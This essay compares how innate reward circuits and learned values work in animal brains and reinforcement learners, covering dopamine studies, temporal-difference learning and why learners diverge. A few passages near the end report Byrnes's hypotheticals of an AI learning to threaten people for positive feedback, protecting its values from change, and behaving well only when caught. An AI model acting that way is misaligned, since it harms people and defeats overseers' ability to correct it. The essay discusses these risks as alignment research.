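A simple detector cannot recognize money, because coins, a bank balance and a promise to pay have no shape, sound or smell in common. Marriages also have no shared sensory feature to detect. A hardwired circuit could plausibly detect the shape of a spider, but it could not detect a spider behind someone's back, which casts no image on the eye. The person knows about that spider only through a belief, and the belief is somewhere in the learned part of the brain.

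Alex Turner turned this into a general argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose programmers want an AI to value trees. After training, its network may well contain a concept of a tree, but the programmers can't write code beforehand that will find the concept, because they don't know where it will be or what form it will take. Turner argues that, for the same reason, genes can't specify in advance a circuit that is active whenever a person thinks about death and inactive otherwise. He says the same of thoughts about one's family, being cheated and another person's higher status. If so, the fear of death and the love of family have to develop from simpler innate ingredients.

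The areas of cortex that specialise in faces complicate this argument. Leopold and Averbeck report that the locations of these areas seem to be genetically determined, although the areas need experience with faces before they work normally. If learned concepts always settled in the same places, genes could specify a circuit that monitored the right place. Turner answers a version of this objection by pointing to people who have been blind from birth. Their cortical areas develop very different functions, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does, so a circuit that monitored a fixed location cannot explain why people care. This answer works well against precise wiring but less well against coarse wiring, in which genes connect a drive to an entire region and the rest is learned.

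In the original essay, Turner gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way for a circuit to check whether someone is thinking about other people. Turner then put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at 8%, and lowered it to 3% in late August 2022. Turner raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers had developed gradient routing, a technique for directing what an artificial network learns into chosen parts of the network.

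One reader of the essay objected that evolution had an easier option than searching the cortex for concepts. Bodies had complex control systems long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns to predict the body's internal signals. When a person thinks about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon, the heart speeds up, and an old circuit can respond to that without access to the concept "weapon". Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism extends to abstract concepts. That is a reasonable question, since the heart also speeds up in situations that aren't dangerous, such as a first date.

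Another reader suggested that genes could pick out a concept by examples. If they encoded rough versions of ten pictures of trees, a process in the mature brain could look for whichever neuron responded most strongly to all ten. Genes might similarly pick out death as the thing that follows severe illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that concepts of death vary too much between cultures for genes to specify them this way, and that children often have to learn that a dead person has not just gone away. People may also fear death simply because dying would prevent everything else they want. The reader answered that the examples need only point vaguely at the right concept, but nobody in the exchange had an experiment to settle the question.

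The dispute is partly over the word "direct", since another critic complained that a method Turner calls roundabout might count as direct for someone else. Both sides accept that genes influence what people value, and Pope wrote that the aim was to find out how. The essay is persuasive as a case against one mechanism, a prewired detector for a learned concept, but its title is broader than that.

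Human desires are too detailed for genes to specify directly, so most of the detail must come from somewhere else. People have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, one reader guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

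### Letting experience fill a gap

Genes can specify part of what an animal's innate circuits detect and leave the rest to early experience. The best-known case is filial imprinting, in which newly hatched birds learn whom to follow. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, became famous for the ducklings that followed him as if he were their mother.

Blumberg's *Development evolving* describes research that found two independent processes in hatchlings, where Lorenz had thought there was a single learning program waiting for a suitable trigger. Chicks are predisposed to turn towards anything that resembles the head and neck of a hen. They then learn the details of whatever they are looking at. In a farmyard this is nearly always their mother, so they learn to recognise her in particular, even though genes could not have specified her individual appearance.

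One of Turner's critics regards imprinting as the general solution to the detection problem. A crude innate circuit picks out the right target well enough during a critical period, and a learned detector then takes over. This would explain mistakes such as imprinting on a human, and sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy might all begin the same way. Turner objected that a chick can see a mother hen, so imprinting does not show how a circuit could find an abstract concept like cheating, which the senses cannot pick up directly. This seems right, but much of what animals care about can be seen, heard or smelled.

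Birdsong is a more elaborate case in which researchers have measured a signal that looks like reward. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song, usually by 35 days of age, and then practises until his own song settles at around 90 days. Nobody feeds him for singing well. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) investigated whether his brain rewards him anyway.

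The researchers let six male finches grow up with their parents for about 47 days and then isolated them. They injected Area X, a brain region involved in singing, with a virus that makes cells produce a fluorescent dopamine sensor, and implanted an optical fibre to read the sensor. From day 61 to day 100, they recorded each bird's songs and dopamine at the same time. The six birds sang 25 distinct syllables in total, and software took 124 acoustic measurements of each performance of a syllable.

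Kasdin and colleagues scored each performance by measuring how far it was from the bird's typical adult version of the same syllable and comparing that distance with the average for the previous 11 performances. Dopamine rose after the best 10% of performances in 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst 10% in all 25. The changes came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. A good performance brought less dopamine if the last few had also been good, as expected of a reward prediction error.

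The dopamine also predicted how the song would change. In each block of 150 performances, the researchers identified which changes in sound went with more dopamine. Over the next 600 performances on the same day, the song shifted toward those changes by a small but statistically significant amount.

The study compared each performance with the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's. If dopamine had reinforced arbitrary variations, the song would have drifted towards them, and the performances with the most dopamine would still have looked closest to the final version. Another analysis helps to rule this out. When a bird was working a sound from the tutor's syllable into its own, the performances that contained the sound came with more dopamine than those that didn't.

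The study is also correlational. Kasdin and colleagues say that proving causation would require switching dopamine on or off for particular syllables while a young bird is learning. Other researchers have already raised the pitch of a syllable in adult finches by activating dopamine fibres whenever the bird sang it high. Researchers still don't know how the brain stores the tutor's song and compares it with the bird's own.

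If the standard interpretation is correct, genes supply a rule like "singing closer to the song you memorised is good", and the tutor supplies the song. Two finches with the same innate rule but different tutors therefore receive different rewards for the same sound. Whether they have the same reward function depends partly on whether the memorised song counts as an input to the function or as part of it. The reward can also depend on the audience. According to Marblestone's article, the same circuits suppress the error signals when a male sings to a potential mate, so he performs his current song instead of revising it.

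### Rewards for thoughts

People can't sense a spider behind their back the way finches can hear themselves sing. For such cases, Byrnes proposes a different mechanism, in which learned predictors called Thought Assessors feed information into the reward function. Each one receives signals from the learning part of the brain, including signals about what the person is thinking, and learns to predict one response of the steering part, such as goosebumps, tears or flight. There might be hundreds or thousands of them.

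Training goes roughly as follows. A person sees a spider, and a hardwired detector triggers a fright. The fright predictor did not predict this, so a correction strengthens its connections from the neurons that were active just before. Some of these neurons represent the concept "spider", wherever that is in this person's cortex. After enough corrections, just the thought of a spider activates the predictor. The steering part receives the prediction that a fright is probably due as one more input, and can respond with a real punishment without needing any information about spiders.

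In symbols, AlphaZero's reward has the form R(final position). In Byrnes's scheme it is more like

reward = R(body, senses, predictions)

where genes fix R and experience shapes the predictions.

An ordinary value function can also generalise from a visible spider to a hidden one, but Byrnes argues that the effect would not last. Suppose that seeing a spider brings a reward of −1, and that a hidden spider starts with a learned value of −0.8 because the two situations are similar. If the reward function cannot detect hidden spiders, the person receives a reward of 0 each time there is one and nothing bad follows. With a learning rate of ½, the value rises to −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1. Eventually the person could remove the negative value of a visible spider by closing their eyes. But if a learned predictor provides input to the reward function, the thought of the hidden spider itself brings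 a negative reward, and the value stays low.

The argument holds only if nothing bad follows. If hidden spiders sometimes bite, an ordinary value function will stay negative too. The predictor also ought to unlearn its response whenever it predicts a fright and no spider appears. Byrnes's model addresses this by letting the steering part sometimes accept a prediction and sometimes override it, but it is far from clear when a real brain would do each.

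Byrnes applies the same idea to social life. "Sympathy Reward" is a supposed innate response to the happiness or suffering of others. It makes a friend's pain unpleasant to see, and to think about when the friend is far away. "Approval Reward" is a response to other people's good opinion. Someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels the pleasure at that moment, although nothing has happened outside their head. People can therefore reward themselves by imagining how they look to others. Byrnes thinks most people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that the result is pride. A teenager whose friends admire baggy jeans feels a little pride when putting on a pair, and a little more when mocking somebody in skinny jeans.

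Marblestone gives the example of a person who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. The hypothalamus has no circuit for "scientist", but the person may still feel shame, because a predictor has learned which thoughts tend to come before the innate response. Laughter could work in a similar way. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which combine a hint of danger with safety, and adults laugh at jokes, which might combine the two more abstractly.

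All of this is conjecture, though some of the components exist in animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to separate compartments of their learning centre, and in mice a circuit in the hypothalamus makes isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterwards. But neither finding shows that learned predictors signal compliments to the human hypothalamus. Marblestone expects that testing the details would take very large brain-mapping projects. The number of daily doses of pride is a guess, and the account is flexible enough to explain most social behaviour after the fact.

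If something like it is true, though, an innate reward function is even less informative by itself. Two people with identical reward circuits could hear the same remark and receive opposite rewards, because one takes it as praise and the other as an insult.

### How hardwired is "hardwired"?

Experiments on mice complicate the account given so far, in which the steering part is a fixed set of circuits built by genes. Male mice attack other males and mate with females without being taught, and neuroscientists had widely assumed that the circuits responsible were hardwired. Caltech's *Nature or Nurture?* describes how Ryan Remedios, Ann Kennedy, David Anderson and colleagues tested this assumption by recording neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, which is in Byrnes's steering part. In experienced males, one group of neurons responded to males and another, with little overlap, responded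 to females.

In male mice that had lived alone since weaning, much the same neurons responded to both sexes, and the mice did little fighting or mating. Separate groups of neurons for males and females appeared after three days of short meetings with other mice, at the same time as the usual behaviour. Thirty minutes with a female was enough to produce both the separation and aggression towards males a day later, while meeting only other males produced neither.

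A defender of the two-part hypothesis could point out that the recordings show activity, not wiring, so the change may have happened in regions that send signals to the hypothalamus. Chen and Macosko accept that the steering part changes during life, for instance at puberty or when an animal's rank changes, and they compare this to updating the variables in a program without rewriting it. Maternal aggression fits their description well. Female laboratory mice are normally peaceful but attack intruders while nursing, and Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit*, traced the change to hypothalamic neurons that are otherwise dormant. The isolated males fit the description less well, because learning to tell two kinds of mouse apart sounds more like what the learning part is supposed to do.

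Blumberg, a psychologist, objects more broadly that people use "instinct" to mean present at birth, unlearned, unchangeable, common to the whole species or due to genes, and often switch between these meanings. A behavior can fit one meaning but not another. Newly hatched ducklings approach their mother's call, for example, but Gilbert Gottlieb found that hearing their own sounds inside the egg shapes this preference. By changing what embryos heard, Gottlieb could make hatchlings prefer the call of another species.

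Even gravity plays a part in normal development. Newborn rats released upside down in warm water normally turn over at once. April Ronca, Jeffrey Alberts and colleagues sent pregnant rats into orbit on the Space Shuttle and brought them back two days before they gave birth. Many of the pups sank to the bottom on their backs without trying to turn, but this deficit disappeared after a week in normal gravity.

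Byrnes calls the genome source code, but biologists have similar doubts about that term. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. Genes contribute to development, which also relies on the egg, the womb and the nest.

Innate rewards are real, even though their circuits have to develop. Nearly all rats grow up in gravity and nearly all ducklings hear themselves in the egg, so the circuits turn out much the same each time, and their development does not matter for most predictions. It does matter when an animal grows up under unusual conditions, as laboratory animals often do. Two male mice with the same genes can respond differently to the same intruder because one once spent half an hour with a female.

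## How rewards become learned values in the brain

An innate circuit can reward an animal for drinking juice, but the reward comes too late to help the animal find that juice. To find it, the animal has to learn the value of the sights, sounds and actions that lead to juice. The leading account of how brains do this uses a rule that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Many artificial agents learn by the same rule.

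### The temporal-difference rule

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a close relative of Q-learning, but in its simplest form it learns a value for each situation, not for each action. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give the prediction error at time t as

δ(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(t) and V(t + 1) are the animal's estimates of the return from this moment and from the next. As in Q-learning, the estimate then moves by a fraction α (the learning rate) of the error:

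new V(t) = old V(t) + α × δ(t)

An animal can learn before all its rewards arrive, because it uses the next moment's estimate of future reward in place of the rewards still to come.

Suppose a light comes on, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and then nothing else happens. The light starts with a value of 0 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the juice arrives | New value of the light |
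|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

An error also occurs when the light comes on. The animal can't tell when that will happen, so the moment before has a value of about 0, and the error (ignoring discounting) equals the light's value. This error grows from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 while the error at the juice shrinks. If the juice fails to arrive on the fourth trial, the error when it was due is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the light's value drops to about 0.44.

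The rule also explains an odd result called blocking. A rat learns that a light predicts food, and then the experimenter adds a sound to the light. The food still comes every time, but the rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already predicts the food, leaving no error to learn from.

### Dopamine neurons and the price of juice

Schultz and other researchers recorded from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, they fired just after the light instead, and the juice no longer affected their firing. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

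These are the errors in the worked example: positive at the juice before learning, positive at the light afterwards, and negative when the juice is missing. The neurons also responded much the same way to a morsel of apple as to juice, and most did not respond to a puff of air on the hand. This is roughly what the algorithm needs, since δ is a single number that does not identify which reward arrived. However, to predict when the juice will come, the model needs a separate signal for each moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might produce such signals.

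The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how dopamine signals could change behaviour. Dopamine neurons send fibres to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain. When an unexpected reward triggers the release of dopamine there, the dopamine strengthens connections that were active just before. The sights and movements that preceded the reward then have a stronger effect next time.

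Value can then spread from the light to earlier cues, much as it spread from the food to the right turn in the rat's maze. If a tone regularly comes before the light, the light produces a positive error, and the tone gains value before any juice appears.

Money could get its value in the same way. No innate circuit recognises a coin, but a child who swaps coins for sweets can learn that coins predict sweets, just as the monkey can learn what the light predicts. Later the coins also predict bus rides, cinema tickets and other things whose value is learned. The rule implies that money should lose this value if shops stop accepting it. The human evidence is less direct than the monkey recordings. Seth Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) cites scans in which money and social rewards produced activity consistent with dopamine release. Such scans measure blood oxygen and can't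 show whether a person learned to value something or was born valuing it.

### Is dopamine really a reward error?

Later experiments have made the picture less tidy. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, gave thirsty mice a tone followed a second later by sweetened water. The mice gradually learned to start licking before the water came, which let them collect it sooner. (They differed a good deal in how much they did this.)

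The experimenters then used light to activate dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. For five mice they did this only on trials when the mouse had licked in advance, and for six others only on trials when it hadn't. The mice that got extra dopamine after early licking licked less in advance than the other group did, although the extra dopamine should encourage early licking if dopamine is a reward error.

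Coddington and colleagues explain this by treating dopamine as a learning rate. In their model the error is a separate signal, based on how quickly the mouse collected the water compared with how quickly it expected to. Extra dopamine speeds up learning whether the error is positive or negative. A mouse that licks early already expects to be quick, so its errors tend to be negative. If the error is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the tendency to lick early falls by 0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the rate, the tendency falls by 0.04.

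When the experimenters used much stronger stimulation on the licking trials, in four new mice, early licking increased. Strong stimulation is common in this field, so some of the evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal may come from unnaturally large doses. The groups were small, the task was simple, and the model fits the strong-stimulation results only with the added assumption that large doses also shift the error. Still, if the learning-rate account is right, a dopamine recording shows how much an animal is learning at a given moment but not what it is learning. Reward does guide behaviour in this account, since the mice got better at collecting water, but researchers have not yet found the signal that guides it.

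Dopamine also seems to respond to prediction errors unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats learning which neutral cues went together, before any of the cues had value. The dopamine tracked errors in predicting the cues as well as errors in predicting reward. Dopamine may therefore help an animal learn the model of the world it uses for planning, as well as its values.

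Even the dopamine response to food depends on how much the animal has had before. Herd notes that four pellets produce a large response if four is the most an animal has had in the experiment, but only about 40% of that response if it has recently had ten. The basic TD rule does not make this adjustment.

### Pressing for food that no longer appeals

A stored value summarizes past rewards, so it can go out of date. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then put them off the pellets by making them ill after they ate some. When the rats later got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing, so they couldn't learn from the test that pressing led to food they now disliked. Rats with a moderate amount of training pressed less than before. Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing. Longer training does not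 always have this effect, and researchers have had trouble reproducing it in people.

The moderately trained rats acted like planners. They could predict that the lever would bring a pellet and judge the pellet by how they now felt about it. The heavily trained rats acted on earlier learning that the illness had not changed. Under the TD rule, the lever's value changes only when the rat presses it and the result is better or worse than expected.

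A later experiment by Bernard Balleine, discussed in Steven Byrnes's *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, found that rats acted on old and new values within a few seconds of each other. One group learned while hungry to press a lever and then open a flap to reach food. When tested full, these rats still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry did the opposite, pressing slowly but opening the flap often. How often the rats pressed the lever depended on their hunger during training, while how often they opened the flap depended on their hunger during the test.

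Some of this persistence may not involve value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for water, depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the tail (rear end) of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved but hardly responded to the reward. This rise shrank as each movement became more predictable from its sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise.

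Greenstreet and colleagues call this signal an action prediction error:

error = action taken − how strongly the situation predicted that action

If a low tone predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.5, turning left gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After much practice, the prediction might be 0.9 and the error only 0.1. Learning from this error strengthens whatever action the mouse took, whether or not it was rewarded.

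The researchers tested whether the signal causes learning by triggering dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over the session, the mice became more likely to make the same choice after the same kind of sound. Stimulation at the time of the reward had no such effect. In a separate test, the mice did not seek out a place where they got the stimulation, which one might expect them to do if they enjoyed it.

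A system that learns only from repetition cannot learn the task by itself. In a computer model, it just repeated its own random choices. With a second system that learned from reward, the model learned faster than the reward system did alone, because once reward had made the right choice common, repetition strengthened it further. Mice seemed to shift from relying on reward to relying on repetition in the same way. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early on, but it disrupted the mice's choices more and more once they were getting about 65% of trials right.

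This would explain the behavior of the heavily trained rats, because a habit that doesn't depend on an estimate of the food's value wouldn't change when the food goes bad. Greenstreet and colleagues did not run that test. If they are right, part of what an animal does reflects how often it has done the same thing before, and reward influences such a habit mainly by getting it started.

### Wanting salt for the first time

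Learned values can also lag behind in the other direction, staying low when an animal comes to need something it has always hated. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed rats a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a sound. Each time, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall when it appeared.

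One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that make the body respond as if it were short of sodium. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day the levers came out again, with no salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Later that day they tasted the salt water and seemed to like it, but this did not make the lever any more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats were no longer drawn to it.

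The TD rule gets this wrong if it uses only a stored value. Suppose the salt lever's value had settled at −1. It would still be −1 when the lever first came out in the new state. When no salt followed, the error would be 0 − (−1) = 1, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value would rise to −0.5, then −0.25, approaching 0. The value could not become positive without a taste of the salt in that state.

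Robinson and Berridge used levers for both sugar and salt, and they accept that experience with the sugar lever may have helped make levers attractive to the rats. But this would not explain why the rats ignored the third lever. The effect also doesn't depend on levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier studies in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When the rats were short of sodium, they sought out that taste on its own, before they had tasted salt in that state.

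Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's appeal at each encounter by combining what the animal has learned with the state of its body. This is a strong argument against the idea that stored values alone determine a cue's appeal. It is a weaker argument against reinforcement learning in general, because a rat that can predict the taste of salt could evaluate that prediction instead of relying on the value it had stored for the lever. But the rat would still need some way of knowing that salt had become good, and it had no experience to learn that from.

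Byrnes's answer is that the knowledge is innate. In this account, the rat learns that the lever means salt. One of the learned predictors from the previous section then signals that salt is coming, whether or not the rat needs sodium. Hardwired circuits respond to that signal with a reward if the rat is short of sodium and a penalty if it isn't.

But rats often fail similar tests. In another experiment that Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the lever, although sugar water would have suited them better. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did favour the lever. The others seemed to need to learn from experience that a drink is especially good when they are thirsty.

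Byrnes suspects that timing explains the difference. The salt came the instant the lever went back into the wall, while the thirsty rats had to press, walk over, open a flap and drink. Specific bodily predictions, such as the taste of salt, may fade over a few seconds or a few intervening steps, while a general sense that a plan is good lasts longer. This would also explain why Balleine's full rats pressed the lever but didn't open the flap. Another possible explanation is that the flap smelled of food, but a follow-up study that varied the distance from the reward more deliberately had results consistent with the timing explanation.

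Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, a plan that kept its old value until the watermelon was in front of him. He began to feel sick only when he got close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

### Refusing a drug because it would feel good

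Many people have never tried heroin and don't intend to, partly because they have heard how good it feels. Their innate reward circuits would respond strongly if they took it, but those circuits can't respond to a dose they never take. Their decision therefore depends on the value they have learned to give to the plan of taking it.

Suppose someone assigns a value of −5 to the plan of taking heroin, and the drug would give a reward of 10. If we ignore later consequences, one dose at a learning rate of 0.5 would raise the value to −5 + 0.5 × (10 + 5) = 2.5, and the person would want more. Someone who understands this has a good reason not to start. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example of avoiding cigarettes to prevent addiction. The rat that always turned left in the maze also left an option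 untried, but only because it didn't know there was anything better on the right.

Refusing heroin does not by itself show that a person's values conflict with their long-run reward. Heroin brings pleasure now and misery later, so a patient agent that cared only about its innate rewards would refuse it too, and this probably explains many people's refusals. In a clearer example from Byrnes, a man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament is offered a drug or a meditation course that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The rewards might last for the rest of his life, but he would refuse because he judges the offer by his current values, and his project would suffer if he stopped caring about it.

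Some people go further and take medicine to change what they will find rewarding. Naltrexone blocks the receptors through which opioids produce their high, and also makes alcohol less enjoyable for many drinkers. Disulfiram interferes with the breakdown of alcohol, so drinking causes flushing and nausea. Someone who thinks in the morning that drinking is a bad idea can take a pill then to protect themselves in case they change their mind by evening.

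Taking naltrexone comes fairly close to editing one's own reward function, because it acts on the brain's response to alcohol. Disulfiram changes only what follows a drink, causing nausea that the reward function already treats as bad. When people choose to take either medicine, their learned values influence which rewards they will receive, and therefore what they will learn next, in a way that someone who knew only the innate reward function would not expect.

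### Are preferences in the critic?

Herd thinks human preferences are largely the output of a critic, or learned value function. In many reinforcement learning systems, the critic's errors train an actor, which chooses what to do. Herd identifies the brain's critic with the dopamine system, the amygdala and some related areas, and its actor with the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. In the strongest version of this view, a person who values freedom has a concept of freedom that triggers dopamine release.

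The same would apply to more ordinary things, such as finishing one part of a computer program. People rarely think a plan through all the way to food or shelter. Like a chess player looking a few moves ahead, they stop at an intermediate point and judge how good it looks. The evidence for such an abstract critic is indirect, as Herd says. One of the more suggestive results is that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond when the animal is about to find out how much water it will get, even though finding out doesn't change the amount.

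Herd argues that a critic can learn to tell a daydream from a plan that is likely to work, which would keep people from rewarding themselves all day by thinking about freedom. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will be hungry in the evening, and the critic will lower the value it assigns to daydreaming. One reader doubted that this would be enough to keep such a flexible critic from rewarding useless thoughts, and thought that fixed social motives must constrain it. The reader added that even these motives could go wrong when members of a group reward one another with admiration until they form a cult.

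Another reader pointed out that heroin would excite their reward system, but that it would be wrong to say they prefer heroin. They located the aversion in the actor, as a result of everything that had happened in their life so far. Someone who studied the reward circuitry apart from the rest of the brain would conclude that the reader values heroin. The reader also suggested that many innate rewards are like a trail of breadcrumbs. They lead a young animal towards useful habits, and evolution did not require the adult to value the rewards themselves.

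Herd answered that the critic evaluates whatever outcome the person has in mind. Heroin looks wonderful to someone thinking only about the first hour, but terrible if they also think about stealing to pay for the next dose. The actor also matters because it helps determine which of these thoughts comes up. Herd agreed that habits can run without the critic, but argued that, apart from errors of generalisation, the critic still controls them because it trained them.

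Part of this disagreement is about words. The reader's "critic" sounds like the innate reward function, while Herd's is a learned value function. Once these are distinguished, both sides agree that a person's preferences can't be inferred from the innate rewards. They still disagree about how much of what people do depends on judgements of value. Greenstreet and colleagues' experiments partly support the reader's view, because a system that doesn't use value came to control the mice's choices, but a mouse choosing between two spouts is very different from a person thinking about heroin.

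Herd hopes that designers could change an AI system's behaviour by giving it a critic and adjusting the critic's values directly. This should change the system's plans, but any habits that bypass the critic would continue until further training replaced them.

### When should values stop changing?

A critic that never stops learning creates a different problem. Its values increasingly match the reward function, including the parts that the designer or evolution got wrong. Byrnes gives the example of an AI system rewarded through human feedback, which may learn that threatening people is a good way to get positive feedback. Similarly, after a few doses of heroin, an addict's values reflect the drug's immediate reward much more accurately than those of someone who has never taken it, but few people would call this an improvement.

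So it might be better to stop updating the agent's values at some point while letting it continue to learn facts. Designers could do this by switching off part of the learning algorithm, or the agent could do it itself by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes expects that capable AI systems will strongly tend to protect their values, because an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve the old ones. He does not think this is inevitable, because people are often glad that their desires have changed with age.

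Human compassion may involve a more selective kind of stopping. Byrnes imagines a powerful being who offers someone a series of trades, each of which harms aliens too far away ever to be seen. The first trade would save 100,000 people from HIV but slightly irritate one alien's eye. By the tenth day, the being is offering a bubble tea in exchange for the loss of an inhabited planet. Most people would refuse that trade, even though no one would find out and they would face no consequences. An AI system that was penalised only when it got caught would learn to accept it.

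Byrnes proposes that people learn what suffering looks like when others are physically present, and that this learning pauses when nobody is there. The learned response still works at a distance, and it doesn't fade when no victim is visible. A similar mechanism could be harmful elsewhere. If the mere thought of a spider causes fear, a person may take that fear as evidence that the spider was dangerous, and may stay afraid even after encountering thousands of harmless garden spiders.

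One reader thought that this gave too much credit to innate compassion, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer and had no objection to slavery. The reader argued that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, and that people absorb it until they feel it. This is a fair argument against treating compassion as the main source of moral values, but it doesn't rule out the pausing mechanism, which would apply to whatever a person had learned to care about.

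Stopping an agent's values from changing also creates problems. Byrnes worries most that the agent's ideas will keep changing even if its values don't. An AI system that values "human flourishing" may learn much more about the world and then find that some new possibility fits part of that idea but conflicts with the rest. A person can consult their own feelings about the new case, but an AI system without human social instincts would need another way to decide.

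The other drawback is that early experience matters more. If an agent keeps learning until its values fit the reward function, people can at least study the reward function to work out what would score highly. If it stops sooner, it keeps whatever it happened to value at the time. Two agents with the same reward function could then end up with different values because they had the same experiences in a different order.

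## Why learners with the same rewards diverge, and what brings them back together

A learner learns only from the rewards that follow its own actions. Its first choices therefore affect what it can find out later, so two learners that start almost alike can drift apart. Random exploration, new surroundings and further practice tend to bring them back together. Experiments on mice and studies of human twins give some idea of which tendency is stronger.

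### Bad luck with the better option

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 1, while option B gives 3 or 0 with equal chance. B is better because its average reward is 1.5. A learner tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. If the averages tie, it stays with B.

Half the learners get 0 from their first try of B. They go back to A, which gives 1 every time, and never have a reason to try B again. The other half get 3 and keep choosing B, but some of them later get enough 0s to pull B's average below 1. For example, a learner that gets 3, 0, 0, 0 from B has an average of 0.75 and switches to A permanently.

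To work out how many learners end up with A, we can keep a score for each one that rises by 2 when B pays 3 and falls by 1 when B pays 0. The learner gives up on B as soon as the score drops below its starting point. Let q be the chance that a score ever drops 1 below where it is now. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it first rises by 2, and then has to drop by 1 three times over. This gives

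q = ½ + ½ × q³

and the answer is about 0.618. (The number 1 also satisfies the equation, but B pays too well for every learner to give it up.) So about 62% of learners settle on A and 38% stay with B, although they all have the same reward function, the same options and the same rule for choosing.

Nearly all the mistakes that last are underestimates, because a learner that underestimates B stops trying it and never finds out that it was wrong. Overestimates get corrected because the learner keeps trying B. Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones as well.

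Learners that have settled on A can recover if they sometimes choose at random. If a learner picks at random one time in ten, it still tries B about once in twenty choices when it prefers A. A learner that has had a single 0 from B needs one reward of 3 to bring its average up to 1.5, and half of these learners get it on their next try of B. In time every learner's average for B approaches 1.5 and they all come to prefer it. They still try A now and then, which lowers their average reward by about 0.025 per choice. This is why Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires an agent to keep trying every action. Random choice is much less practical when there are thousands of options, or when a bad result is an injury instead of a 0.

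Real animals can also keep to a poor strategy when a better one is available. Faure and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice moved between three spots in an open arena. Each spot had a different chance of giving them rewarding electrical brain stimulation (100%, 50% or 25%), and a mouse could not get two rewards in a row at the same spot. Going back and forth between the two best spots would be rewarded 75% of the time, and going round all three only about 58%. Most mice mixed the two strategies, and each mouse's mixture stayed much the same from session to session. However, the stimulation may not have felt equally good to every mouse, since no two electrodes sit in exactly the same place.

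### One task, several strategies

In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025), Liebana, Laffere and colleagues followed mice of one inbred strain from their first day on a task until they were good at it. Each mouse's head was held still in front of a screen. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the middle. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and the mouse had a 50% chance of water whichever way it turned the wheel.

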